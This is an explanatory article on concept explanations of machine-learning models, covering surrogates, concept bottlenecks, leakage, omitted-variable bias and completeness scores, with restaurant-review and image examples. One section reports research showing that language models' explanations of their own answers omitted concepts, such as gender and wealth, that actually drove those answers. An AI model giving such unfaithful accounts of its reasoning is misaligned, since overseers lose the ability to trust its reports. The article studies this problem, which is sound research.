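# Omitted concepts, completeness scores and residual pathways in concept explanations

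## What is a concept explanation, and what can its vocabulary leave out?

A concept explanation explains a machine-learning model's output in terms of a short, fixed list of ideas that people already use. Suppose a model reads restaurant reviews and predicts a rating from one to five stars. Some explanations highlight the words that most affected the prediction, whereas a concept explanation quantifies how much the food, service, ambiance and noise each moved the rating. In *LIBERTy*, a benchmark for such methods, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) consider concept explanations especially relevant for decision-makers and end users, who tend to think in terms like "service" rather than individual words.

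The predictor is the model being explained. The concept vocabulary is the list of named concepts, here food, service, ambiance and noise. A predictor's reliance on a concept is how much its output changes when that concept changes and the others stay fixed. A predictor can also rely on concepts that aren't on the list. If long waits lower its ratings, waiting time is an omitted concept, and the explanation may attribute its effect to a named concept that often goes with it, such as service, an error called misattribution.

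### Surrogates and concept bottlenecks

Researchers build concept explanations in two main ways. One is to leave the predictor alone and fit a simpler model, a surrogate, that reproduces its outputs from concept values. In the linear case, with $c_j$ standing for the value of concept $j$ in a review, the surrogate is

$$s(c) = b_0 + b_{\text{food}}c_{\text{food}} + b_{\text{service}}c_{\text{service}} + b_{\text{ambiance}}c_{\text{ambiance}} + b_{\text{noise}}c_{\text{noise}}$$

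and each weight $b_j$ is an estimate of the predictor's reliance on one concept. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, tested a surrogate of this kind, a logistic regression called the S-Learner. To estimate the effect of better service on a review's rating, they changed the service value in the surrogate's input and took the difference between its two outputs. The method needs no access to the predictor's insides. It does need concept values for every review, and Abraham and colleagues took those from a separate classifier, so the explanation inherits that classifier's mistakes.

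The other way is to build the concepts into the predictor. A concept bottleneck model first predicts the named concepts from the input and then predicts its output from those concepts alone: $\hat{y} = h(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the text $x$ into concept values and $h$ turns the values into a rating. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its current form on images, with ten clinical concepts for grading knee x-rays and 112 attributes for identifying birds. They compared three ways to train it:

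- Independent training fits $g$ to the concept labels and $h$ to the true concept values separately, though at test time $h$ receives $g$'s predictions.
- Sequential training fits $g$ first and then fits $h$ to the concept values that $g$ predicts.
- Joint training fits both together, minimising the error on the final output plus $\lambda$ times the error on the concepts.

On the bird dataset, joint training gave an error rate of 19.9%, compared with 24.0% for independent training and 24.3% for sequential training. An ordinary network without concept supervision had an error rate of 17.5%. Koh and colleagues attribute the joint model's advantage over the other two concept models to its freedom to modify the concepts to suit the task.

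A bottleneck usually passes on a continuous score for each concept, and that score can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. For example, a "service" score of 0.31 where 0.35 would do could encode that the diner waited a long time, which $h$ could then use. Information in a concept's representation beyond the value of the concept is called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines it using mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. If $C_i$ is the true label of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of that concept and $Y$ is the task label, then task leakage occurs when $I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$. Inter-concept leakage occurs when $I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$ for some other concept $j$.

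Early evidence of the problem came from Koh and colleagues, who found that when they set $\lambda$ very low on the x-rays, replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. A year later, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, and that neither joint nor sequential training met the goals set for these models. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's in the Bottle?*, a survey of more than 100 works, that independent training reduces leakage, though it may need concept labels to train both halves.

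In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) put language models through a bottleneck of the four restaurant concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise). The accuracy of RoBERTa, a pretrained text model, at five-way star rating fell only from 71.4% to 71.0%. But joint training may have let other information leak through the four concept scores, so the small drop doesn't show that ratings depend almost entirely on these concepts.

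### Changing one concept at a time

Saying that a model relies on a concept is a claim about what would happen if the concept changed, and there are two places to make that change. A concept intervention makes it inside the model. For example, we can set the service score to "positive", leave the other scores alone, and read off the new rating. Tan and colleagues set a concept to negative, unknown or positive by moving its activation to the 5th, 50th or 95th percentile of its usual range. On the x-rays, which are graded from 0 to 3, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. This kind of intervention can change only named concepts, so it cannot change waiting time in a bottleneck whose four scores do not include it.

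A counterfactual edit makes the change in the input. Someone rewrites the review so that one concept differs and everything else is meant to stay the same, then runs the predictor on both versions. This works on any predictor. The restaurant example comes from CEBaB, a dataset by Abraham and colleagues that is based on such edits.

They started with 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them towards set goals, such as making the food bad or removing any sign of what the service was like. The result is 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each text as positive, negative or unknown on each of the four concepts, and five gave it an overall star rating. One of their toy examples, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", has positive food and ambiance, negative service, unknown noise and four stars. Changing the waiter from rude to friendly raises the rating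 to five stars.

For a pair of texts like these, the individual causal concept effect is the change in the predictor's output,

$$\text{effect} = f(x^{c'}) - f(x^{c})$$

where $x^{c}$ is the review with the concept at its old value and $x^{c'}$ is the version with the new one. The output $f$ is a list of probabilities, one per star rating. If the friendly waiter raises the probability of five stars from 0.2 to 0.7, the five-star entry of the effect is 0.5. The error of an explanation method is the average distance between these measured effects and the effects the method estimates. Abraham and colleagues computed it with three distances: one compares only the direction of the two effects, one only their size, and the ordinary Euclidean distance compares both.

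For BERT, another pretrained text model, the surrogate had a Euclidean error of 0.74, compared with 0.94 for random guessing. A crude baseline, which uses a different real review with the wanted concept labels instead of a rewritten one, had an error of 0.81. When only size was scored, the baseline had the lower error, at 0.44 compared with the surrogate's 0.54. Methods have advanced since 2022, but Toker and colleagues still found substantial room for improvement across the methods they tested in 2026.

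The measure can miss omitted concepts because every edit in CEBaB targets food, service, ambiance or noise. A method could have no error and still leave out waiting time. An edit can also change more than the single concept that the formula assumes. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" becomes "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The majority of labellers read the ambiance as negative in one version and unknown in the other, so the pair counts as an ambiance edit, and the star rating rises from one to five. But the edit changed the diner's whole opinion, which none of the four concepts covers. Such pairs may not be typical, since when two workers edited the same review towards the same goal, most of the resulting ratings differed by at most one star.

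Toker and colleagues object that human edits only approximate the true counterfactual, and that four concepts and short reviews are too simple a test. In their own benchmark, they specify a causal model of how the concepts produce a text, and a language model generates both the original text and its counterfactual from it. The counterfactual is exact under that causal model, but the texts are synthetic.

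### Three ways a vocabulary falls short

A vocabulary can omit a concept because nobody thought of it. One CEBaB reviewer complains of rubbery pasta and a 45-minute wait. A worker rewrote the review to praise the food but kept the complaint about the wait, and the rating rose from one star to three. The wait may be part of why it rose no further, but waiting time is not among CEBaB's four concepts. A labeller could file it under service, which would then get credit for some of the effect of waiting time. When Tan and colleagues asked ChatGPT what else matters in judging a restaurant, it proposed nine more concepts, including waiting time, price, location and cleanliness. This helps, but only with concepts that a language model readily generates.

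A concept can also come to mind and still go unlabelled. Tan and colleagues kept six of the nine proposed concepts and dropped those that too few reviews mention. Parking was unknown in 98% of 8,113 reviews and Wi-Fi in 99.4%. Dropping them makes sense for training, but about 160 reviews expressed a view on parking, and parking may have decided those diners' ratings. Concepts more often go unlabelled because of cost. Espinosa Zarlenga calls incomplete vocabularies the typical case in practice, because concept labels are expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Researchers have responded with completeness scores, which measure how much of a predictor's performance or behaviour the named concepts can recover, and residual pathways, which let other information reach the output.

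The third failure, bad labelling, is harder to spot because the concept's name still appears in the explanation. ChatGPT's labels for the original four concepts matched the human labels at rates ranging from 69% for ambiance to 79% for service. For images, many pipelines take their labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that such labels are only as reliable as CLIP.

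A labelling scheme can lose information even when the labeller follows it perfectly. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) used a prompt that has a language model mark "good service" as 1 if present and 0 otherwise. A review that describes a rude waiter and a review that never mentions the staff both get 0. Yet in CEBaB, changing service from negative to unmentioned raises BERT's predicted rating by 0.89 stars on average. A surrogate fitted to the 0/1 labels cannot represent that difference, so part of "service" is in effect an omitted concept, even though service is on the list.

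### Missing from the list or missing from the review

A review that never mentions noise is different from a vocabulary that doesn't include noise as a concept. CEBaB labels noise "unknown" when a review doesn't mention it, and this is the majority label for noise in 5,883 of 9,541 texts. Many bottleneck models have no "unknown" value. Knab and colleagues observe that a score of zero can mean weak evidence for a concept, evidence against it, or no information.

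The absence of a concept can also change a prediction. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies this in image classifiers and uses the term "encoded absence" for cases where a neuron responds more strongly because a concept is not in the picture. In its example, a network's confidence that a dog is an Irish setter rises when the snouts of other breeds are absent. The restaurant predictor shows a similar effect on a small scale, since deleting a favourable remark about noise lowers BERT's rating by 0.23 stars on average. An explanation can report that effect because noise is on the list of concepts and "unknown" is one of its values. If the predictor also gave lower ratings to reviews that never mention price, the same explanation could not report it, because price is not on the list.

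### The right rating and the predicted rating

Explaining why a review deserves three stars is different from explaining why a predictor gave it three. CEBaB allows a direct comparison of the two because people also rated the edited texts. The table shows the average change in stars that Abraham and colleagues report when an edit changes a concept from negative to positive.

| Concept | Human ratings | BERT's predictions |
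|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues call the two sets of figures well aligned. The order of the concepts is the same, but the sizes differ, and BERT reacts to service almost 50% more strongly than the human raters do. Some of that gap may come from the choice of texts, since the human averages cover the whole dataset and BERT's may not.

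A predictor can use a concept that plays no part in producing the right answer. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany severe arthritis without causing it. If a model grades arthritis by swelling, a faithful explanation has to report that, whether or not a doctor would agree with the method. Similarly, a surrogate fitted to the human star ratings of restaurants in CEBaB and used to explain BERT would probably understate how much BERT relies on service, even if every concept were named and every label were correct.

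## Why does a missing concept shift credit to the concepts that remain?

Credit shifts because of what statisticians call omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the remaining variables get credit for its effect to the extent that they predict the omitted variable. A linear surrogate is a regression of a predictor's outputs on concept values, so it has the same problem, and simple algebra gives the size of the error.

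### The formula

Suppose a predictor's output is a weighted sum of the named concepts $c_j$ and one omitted concept $u$:

$$f = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j c_j + \gamma u$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the predictor's reliance on named concept $j$, and $\gamma$ is its reliance on the omitted one. The surrogate has only the $c_j$ to work with. To find the weights that least squares will give them, first regress the omitted concept on the named ones:

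$$u = \delta_0 + \sum_j \delta_j c_j + r$$

The remainder $r$ is the part of $u$ that no weighted sum of the named concepts can predict, so it is uncorrelated with all of them. Putting this expression for $u$ into the first equation gives

$$f = (\beta_0 + \gamma\delta_0) + \sum_j (\beta_j + \gamma\delta_j)\,c_j + \gamma r$$

The last term behaves like noise. With enough data, the surrogate's weight on concept $j$ is therefore

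$$b_j = \beta_j + \gamma\delta_j$$

The misattribution to concept $j$ is the product $\gamma\delta_j$. It is zero if the predictor doesn't rely on the omitted concept ($\gamma = 0$) or if the omitted concept has no linear relationship with concept $j$ once the other named concepts are held fixed ($\delta_j = 0$).

If neither condition holds, collecting more reviews makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) reports a simulation of a related case, in which a hidden factor affected both the inputs and the concept labels. The resulting bias persisted as the sample size increased. The paper proposes a two-stage regression as a remedy.

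### Service and waiting time

Take a restaurant predictor that relies on service and waiting time, and a vocabulary that includes only service. Put both concepts on a standard scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let higher values of waiting time mean a shorter wait. Suppose that the two correlate at 0.6 and that the predictor's score is

$$f = 0.5 \times \text{service} + 1.0 \times \text{waiting time}$$

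On a standard scale, the coefficient from regressing one variable on another is just their correlation, so $\delta = 0.6$ and the surrogate's weight on service is

$$0.5 + 1.0 \times 0.6 = 1.1$$

Someone reading the explanation would expect a one-standard-deviation improvement in service to add 1.1 to the score. If the wait stayed the same, the improvement would add 0.5, so the explanation shows more than double the true reliance on service.

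The figure of 1.1 is still the average difference in score between reviews whose service differs by one standard deviation, and it includes the effect of the shorter wait that usually comes with better service. It is the best weight for predicting scores from service alone, so checking the surrogate's predictions on more reviews of the same kind won't expose the error.

The sign can be wrong too. If the predictor's true weight on service were −0.3, the surrogate's weight would be −0.3 + 0.6 = +0.3, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the predictor doesn't mark restaurants down for good service. If the predictor ignored service, the surrogate would still give it a weight of 0.6.

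Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, compare that last case to ice cream and sunburn. Hot weather raises ice-cream sales and comes with strong sunlight, so sales rise along with sunburn without causing it. They found a similar pattern in concepts extracted automatically from text classifiers. On film reviews, one set of extracted concepts reproduced a classifier's predictions 85% of the time, yet removing a single concept changed that figure by only 0.01 percentage points on average. Redundancy could explain part of this, since removing one of several overlapping concepts has little effect.

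The same arithmetic means something different for a concept bottleneck model. With independent training, the second half of the model learns to predict diners' star ratings from the true concept values. If diners' ratings followed the formula above, that half would learn a weight of 1.1 on service, and the finished model would rely on service that much. Its explanation would describe the model correctly but misstate how much service matters to diners. With joint training, the service score could also leak information about waiting time, and part of its weight would then reflect the effect of the wait.

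### Which named concept gets the credit?

With more than one named concept, it's tempting to assume that each absorbs credit in line with its correlation with the omitted one. The formula gives a different answer. Add food to the vocabulary, with a correlation of 0.5 with service and 0.3 with waiting time. The coefficients from regressing waiting time on both named concepts satisfy

$$\delta_{\text{service}} + 0.5\,\delta_{\text{food}} = 0.6$$

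$$0.5\,\delta_{\text{service}} + \delta_{\text{food}} = 0.3$$

The solution is $\delta_{\text{service}} = 0.6$ and $\delta_{\text{food}} = 0$. Service still absorbs 0.6, and food absorbs nothing even though it correlates with waiting time. Food's correlation of 0.3 is fully explained by its link with service (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3), so food adds no information about the wait once service is known.

So credit depends on partial association, the association that remains when the other named concepts are held fixed. In the next table, only the correlation between food and waiting time changes.

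| Correlation of food with waiting time | Credit absorbed by service | Credit absorbed by food |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0.0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

In the bottom row, food has no correlation with waiting time but still gets a spurious weight of −0.4. So an auditor who suspects that a particular concept was omitted can't rule out misplaced credit to a named concept just by checking that the two are uncorrelated.

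Naming more concepts can make an explanation less accurate. When several concepts are missing, each contributes its own $\gamma\delta_j$, and the contributions can cancel. Suppose the predictor also marks restaurants down for high prices, with a weight of −1.0, and price correlates at 0.6 with service and not at all with waiting time. With service as the only named concept, its weight comes out as 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.5, which is its true value. If waiting time is added to the vocabulary but price is still left out, the weight on service falls to about −0.44, and waiting time gets a weight of about 1.56 instead of its true value of 1.0.

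In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) apply the argument to concept explanations of text models and test it on the CEBaB restaurant dataset. In their causal graph, the state of the world influences both named and unnamed concepts, so they can correlate even if neither affects the other. For example, understaffing could cause both rude service and long waits.

They hid one or two of the four concepts from an S-Learner surrogate and measured its error against the human-edited reviews. Hiding a second concept raised the average Euclidean error from 1.10 to 1.29 for BERT, from 1.15 to 1.30 for RoBERTa, and from 0.90 to 0.95 for Llama 3, a newer and larger language model. Their own method, which adds computed "pseudo-concepts" to the surrogate, had lower errors.

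We would expect these increases from the formula, but misattribution may not be their only cause. Gao and Chen define the surrogate's estimate as its output for the changed concepts minus the predictor's output for the original review. A surrogate with fewer concepts reproduces the predictor less well, which raises the error in this estimate even if every remaining weight is correct.

### Beyond linear surrogates

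A more flexible surrogate could replace each weight with a curve. Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of the formula that covers this case. Suppose the output is a sum of two functions, one of the variables in the model and the other of the omitted ones. The function that minimises squared error is then

$$g^*(c) = f_c(c) + \mathbb{E}[f_u(u) \mid c]$$

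where $f_c$ is the effect of the included variables and $f_u$ is the effect of the omitted ones. The second term is the part of the omitted effect that the included variables can predict in any way at all, and the bias vanishes only if that term is zero.

Zero correlation between the missing concept and those that remain isn't enough to stop a flexible surrogate from shifting credit. Waits might be short at terrible restaurants, because they are empty, and at superb ones, because they have plenty of staff. Service and waiting time could then be uncorrelated, and a linear surrogate that omits waiting time would still give service its correct weight. A flexible surrogate would fit the U-shaped effect of waiting time and credit it to service.

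Pfeuffer and colleagues trained networks to predict high alcohol consumption from brain scans in the UK Biobank, a large health study, and resampled the training data so that age was correlated with high consumption. On test data without that correlation, the network's ranking score, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.70 to about 0.62. The network had picked up age from the scans and used it. As with the bottleneck trained on diners' ratings, this reliance is real, and the mistake is about what the rest of the scan reveals.

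They also show that removing the correlation afterwards doesn't undo the bias in general. In the restaurant example, suppose an analyst later obtains waiting times and subtracts the part of the surrogate's output that waiting time can predict. The result is 1.1 × (service − 0.6 × waiting time). This is uncorrelated with waiting time, but the weight on service is still 1.1. To get 0.5, the analyst has to include waiting time in the regression.

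Logistic surrogates have a further complication. Many classifiers output a probability, and a logistic regression models the log-odds of that probability as a weighted sum. Leaving out a concept that affects the outcome changes the other weights even if the omitted concept is independent of all of them. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. *Making apples from oranges*, a paper on medical statistics, illustrates it with a randomised trial:

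$$\text{log-odds}(Y = 1) = \log(10) \times X + C$$

where $X$ is a treatment assigned by coin flip and $C$ is a patient characteristic spread evenly between −10 and 10. For any given value of $C$, the treatment multiplies the odds by 10. If we leave $C$ out and compare the two groups as a whole, the ratio works out at only about 1.6. Nothing is confounded here, because the coin flip made $X$ independent of $C$.

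*Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* shows in simulations that this shift has the opposite sign to the effect being estimated, so it pulls the estimate towards zero. The shift grows with the strength of both variables' effects and disappears if either effect is zero. In a logistic surrogate, it can partly offset the credit absorbed through correlation. If the restaurant formula gave the log-odds of a good rating and both concepts were normally distributed, the weight on service would be about 1.0 instead of 1.1. If the concepts were also uncorrelated, it would be about 0.4 instead of 0.5. Fitting a linear surrogate to the predictor's log-odds, when available, avoids the shrinkage and leaves only the misattribution in the original formula.

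Interactions cause a different problem. Suppose that good service counts for more when the wait is short:

$$f = 0.5 \times \text{service} + 1.0 \times \text{waiting time} + 0.4 \times \text{service} \times \text{waiting time}$$

The predictor's reliance on service is now 0.5 + 0.4 × waiting time. It is 0.1 when the wait is one standard deviation worse than average and 0.9 when it is one standard deviation better. A vocabulary without waiting time can't represent this variation. If the concepts are normally distributed, a linear surrogate still gives service a weight of 1.1 for every review, which is above both figures. A flexible surrogate fits 1.1 × service + 0.24 × service², which makes the effect of service curved when it isn't in the predictor. The theorem by Pfeuffer and colleagues assumes that effects add up, and they leave interactions for future work.

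### Taking snow out of the vocabulary

The most direct demonstration comes from image models. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) presents a method that explains why a classifier got a particular image wrong. For each concept, the method finds a direction in the classifier's internal representation that separates images with the concept from images without it. It then searches for a small combination of these directions that would correct the prediction when added to the misclassified image's representation. The concepts with the largest scores form the explanation.

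To test the method, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers to tell apart cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, and gave each one a known flaw. One classifier's training photos of dogs all had snow in them, and it recognised 76% of dogs in snow but only 12% of dogs without it. They ran the method on 50 mistakes per classifier with a bank of 168 concepts. When the bank included the true cause, the method ranked it among the top three concepts for 95% of mistakes on average, and for every one of the snow classifier's mistakes.

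Then they removed the true cause from the bank and reran the analysis. The table lists the five concepts with the best average rank in some of the 20 cases.

| Animal and removed cause | Concepts named instead |
|---|---|
| Dog, snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Dog, bed | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Cat, grass | Tree, mouth, field, path, blind |
| Cat, keyboard | Cat, computer, inside arm, paper, faucet |
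| Bear, chair | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |

Abid and colleagues say that the substitutes hint at the missing concept in almost all the cases, so a rich enough bank is still useful when it lacks the cause. That's fair for the bed, where "sofa", "bedclothes" and "headboard" clearly suggest a bedroom. It's less convincing for snow, where "mountain" is a hint but "car", "minibike" and "headlight" would lead a developer to look for vehicles.

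Hints are also easier to recognise when you already know the answer. A harder test would be to show people the five substitutes and ask them to name the missing cause, but the paper has no user study. It also reports only the substitutes' ranks, so we can't tell whether their scores were noticeably lower than snow's had been. If they were, low scores might be a sign that a concept is missing.

These substitutions don't follow the regression formula exactly, because they depend on how similar the concept directions are inside the network as well as on which things appear together in photos. "Dog" and "muzzle" also aren't clear mistakes, since making an image more dog-like is a reasonable way to get it classified as a dog. The main result still matches the formula's prediction, because the method kept producing explanations from whatever related concepts remained after the true cause was removed.

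The same thing happened without anyone deliberately removing a concept when Abid and colleagues applied the method to a skin-disease classifier. The method sometimes suggested "water" or "ashcan", perhaps because those concepts resemble skin textures that weren't in the bank. They note that a user can easily discard such suggestions. But a plausible substitute, such as service in place of waiting time, gives the user no reason for suspicion.

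### Do counterfactual edits avoid the problem?

All of these errors come from estimating a concept's effect without changing that concept alone in the input. A counterfactual edit changes only that concept. If someone rewrites a review so that service improves by one standard deviation and the wait stays the same, the score rises by 0.5 in the first example and falls by 0.3 in the example with a negative weight. Both results are correct. The editor doesn't need to have thought of waiting time as a concept, and only has to leave the words about it unchanged.

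This advantage depends on the edit changing only the service. If rewriting a review to improve the service also improves the wait by $k$ standard deviations, the measured effect is 0.5 + 1.0 × $k$. If the editor improves the wait by as much as usually accompanies better service, $k = 0.6$ and the measured effect is 1.1 again.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used edits to check the explanations that language models write for their own answers. These are concept explanations in a loose sense, with the model choosing which concepts to mention. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender, the omitted concept, and instead credited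 age, traits and skills.

The full method works as follows:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts in each question and suggests other values for them.
2. It rewrites the question to change one concept, either by replacing its value or by removing the information.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is the difference between the answers before and after the edit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.
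4. A Bayesian model pools the results across questions, on the assumption that similar concepts have effects of similar size.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations present them as influential.

Matton and colleagues tested three models from 2023 and 2024 on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. A score of 1 would mean that the concepts a model cites perfectly match those that affect its answers.

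| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty ranges overlap heavily, so the order of the models could easily change with more questions. The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks who is incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never cited wealth and always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. When the question included the wealth information, GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and attributed this to the question's ambiguity. When the edit removed that information, it often picked the man who was asking for help. A surrogate without wealth in its vocabulary could not have revealed this effect.

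The medical questions show where edits fail. Matton and colleagues only removed concepts from these questions, because it's hard to judge what a small change in a clinical value should do. One question describes a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and is "noted to be anorexic". All three models cited the eating disorder in every explanation, yet removing it from the question had an effect of at most 0.04. Taken at face value, this makes the explanations look badly unfaithful.

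But in the edited question, the patient still insists she isn't underweight, calls herself fat and refuses hospital meals. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could infer the eating disorder from these details, in which case the edit didn't really remove it. They didn't test this, but suggest removing correlated concepts together in future work.

Removing a concept gives it too little credit, whereas the surrogate gives too much credit to service, the concept that remains. In a review where both service and waiting time are one standard deviation above average, suppose someone deletes the remark about the wait and the predictor fills the gap with 0.6, the value that usually accompanies such service. The score then drops by only 0.4, although the true weight on waiting time is 1.0.

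This also complicates edits to service. If a review never mentions the wait and a predictor infers it from the service, changing the service moves the predictor's score by 1.1. Whether the predictor is relying on the service or on an inferred wait is partly a matter of definition, because the review has no words about the wait to hold fixed. Stating the same wait in both versions of the review would largely settle the question.

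Replacing a value causes fewer problems than removing it. In an example from Matton and colleagues, a model may infer a person's race from their name if an edit removes the race. If the edit states a different race instead, the model can use the stated one.

Even replacements need checking. In a manual review of 50 edited questions from each dataset, Matton and colleagues found errors in 6% of the social bias questions and 10% of the medical ones. One edit meant to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman also swapped their genders, so any effect of gender would count as an effect of race. Another meant to remove a patient's vital signs also deleted his body mass index. Errors this rare probably don't distort the averages much, but one could decide the result for a single question.

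And like the edits in CEBaB, these measure only the concepts that someone, or some model, has listed.

### How large could the error be?

Sometimes nobody can run the edit, for instance when the outcome is how people reacted to posts they have already read. In *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) study how one feature of a text affects such an outcome. They distinguish the feature's natural effect, which includes the effect of whatever tends to come with it, from its isolated effect, for which the rest of the text has the same distribution whether or not the feature is present. In the restaurant example, 1.1 corresponds to the natural effect of service and 0.5 to the isolated effect.

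To estimate the isolated effect, researchers have to adjust for the rest of the text. No list of variables captures everything in the text, so they use a summary, such as counts of word categories or a language model's numerical representation. Whatever the summary leaves out is an omitted variable. Two measures indicate how much it could bias the estimate.

The first, fidelity, is the average squared error when a model predicts the outcome $Y$ from the feature and the summary:

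$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - g)^2\big]$$

where $g$ is the model's prediction. A large value leaves a lot of variation for omitted concepts to explain.

The second, overlap, measures whether texts with similar summaries differ in the feature. Let $p$ be the probability that a text with a given summary has the feature. The estimator gives a text a weight $\alpha$ of $1/p$ if it has the feature and $-1/(1-p)$ if it doesn't, and the measure is

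$$\nu^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2\big]$$

If half the texts with each summary have the feature, $\nu^2$ is 4. If 99% of them do, $\nu^2$ is about 101, because the estimate then depends on rare texts with very large weights. Lower is better for both measures.

Together they limit the bias:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \sigma\,\nu\,C_Y\,C_D$$

The analyst has to choose $C_Y$ and $C_D$, because they can't be determined from the data. $C_Y$ measures how much the omitted information would help to predict the outcome, and $C_D$ measures how much it would change the weights. They correspond to $\gamma$ and $\delta$ in the linear formula, and if either is zero, so is the bias. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) includes a third factor, $\rho$, for how closely the two kinds of missing information match. The bias is small if the omitted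 details that affect the outcome aren't the ones that affect the weights. Lin et al. use the bound to estimate how badly a language model might perform on texts unlike its training data.

Lin and colleagues define the robustness value as the size of the estimated effect divided by $\sigma\nu$. For an estimate of 0.6 with $\sigma = 1$ and $\nu = 2$, it is 0.3. Omitted concepts could then reverse the sign of the estimate only if $C_Y \times C_D$ exceeded 0.3. This could happen if both were 0.6, which gives a product of 0.36, but not if both were 0.5, which gives 0.25.

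Improving one of the two measures usually worsens the other. A richer summary predicts the outcome better, but it also makes it easier to predict whether the feature is present, which worsens overlap. Extending a concept vocabulary involves the same trade-off. If the list includes "polite staff" and "attentive staff" as well as "service", there are few reviews in which service changes and the other two don't.

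Lin and colleagues first tried the measures on Amazon reviews with simulated "helpful" votes, which depended on ten word categories in a known way. They estimated the effect of one category at a time, adjusting for two to nine of the others. As they included more categories, the estimates moved closer to the true effect. Fidelity improved, overlap got worse, and the robustness value rose overall.

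The second test used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. The results were much less clear. Every estimate had a confidence interval wide enough to include both the trial's result and zero. Some estimates of $\nu^2$ were negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues attribute the negative values to noise. Compressing two of the language-model representations to 200 dimensions, however, brought their estimates inside the trial's confidence interval.

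To judge what values of $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are realistic, they left out information they knew was relevant. They dropped word categories such as exercise and healing, and in a harsher test they masked the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss". For one of the best summaries, the lower bound on the effect stayed positive each time. So omitting information of similar strength wouldn't reverse that estimate, although sampling noise still could. The comparison also assumes that the unknown concept is no stronger than the known ones, which may be false for a model with a hidden objective.

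## How is the completeness of a concept vocabulary measured?

A completeness score measures how closely a predictor's predictions can be reproduced from the values of the named concepts alone. If those concepts accounted for everything the predictor does, their values would be enough. A low score is a reason to look for omitted concepts, so an auditor can find out that something is missing before knowing which concept it is.

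### Recovering predictions from concept scores

Much of the later work builds on a score for neural networks that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Split the predictor in two at an intermediate layer. The first part, $\phi$, turns an input $x$ into activations, the list of numbers that the layer computes. The second part, $h$, turns those activations into a probability for each class.
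2. Represent each concept as a direction in the space of activations, a vector $c_j$ of length 1.
3. Take the inner product of the activations with each direction. A large value means that the input is close to the concept. Set values below a threshold $\beta$ to zero, because a small value means only that the input isn't close, and rescale the list to length 1. If the input has several parts, such as the phrases of a review, do this for each part and join the lists. The result is the concept score $v(x)$.
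4. Train a map $g$ that turns concept scores back into activations, and feed its output to $h$.
5. Compare the accuracy of these predictions with the accuracy of the original predictor on held-out data.

For example, suppose the inner products for one phrase are 0.4 for service, 0.3 for food, 0.1 for ambiance and −0.2 for noise, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The threshold sets the last two to 0, and rescaling gives 0.8, 0.6, 0 and 0, which are the only inputs to the map $g$.

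The completeness score is the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting $a_r$, the accuracy of random guessing, from both:

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r}$$

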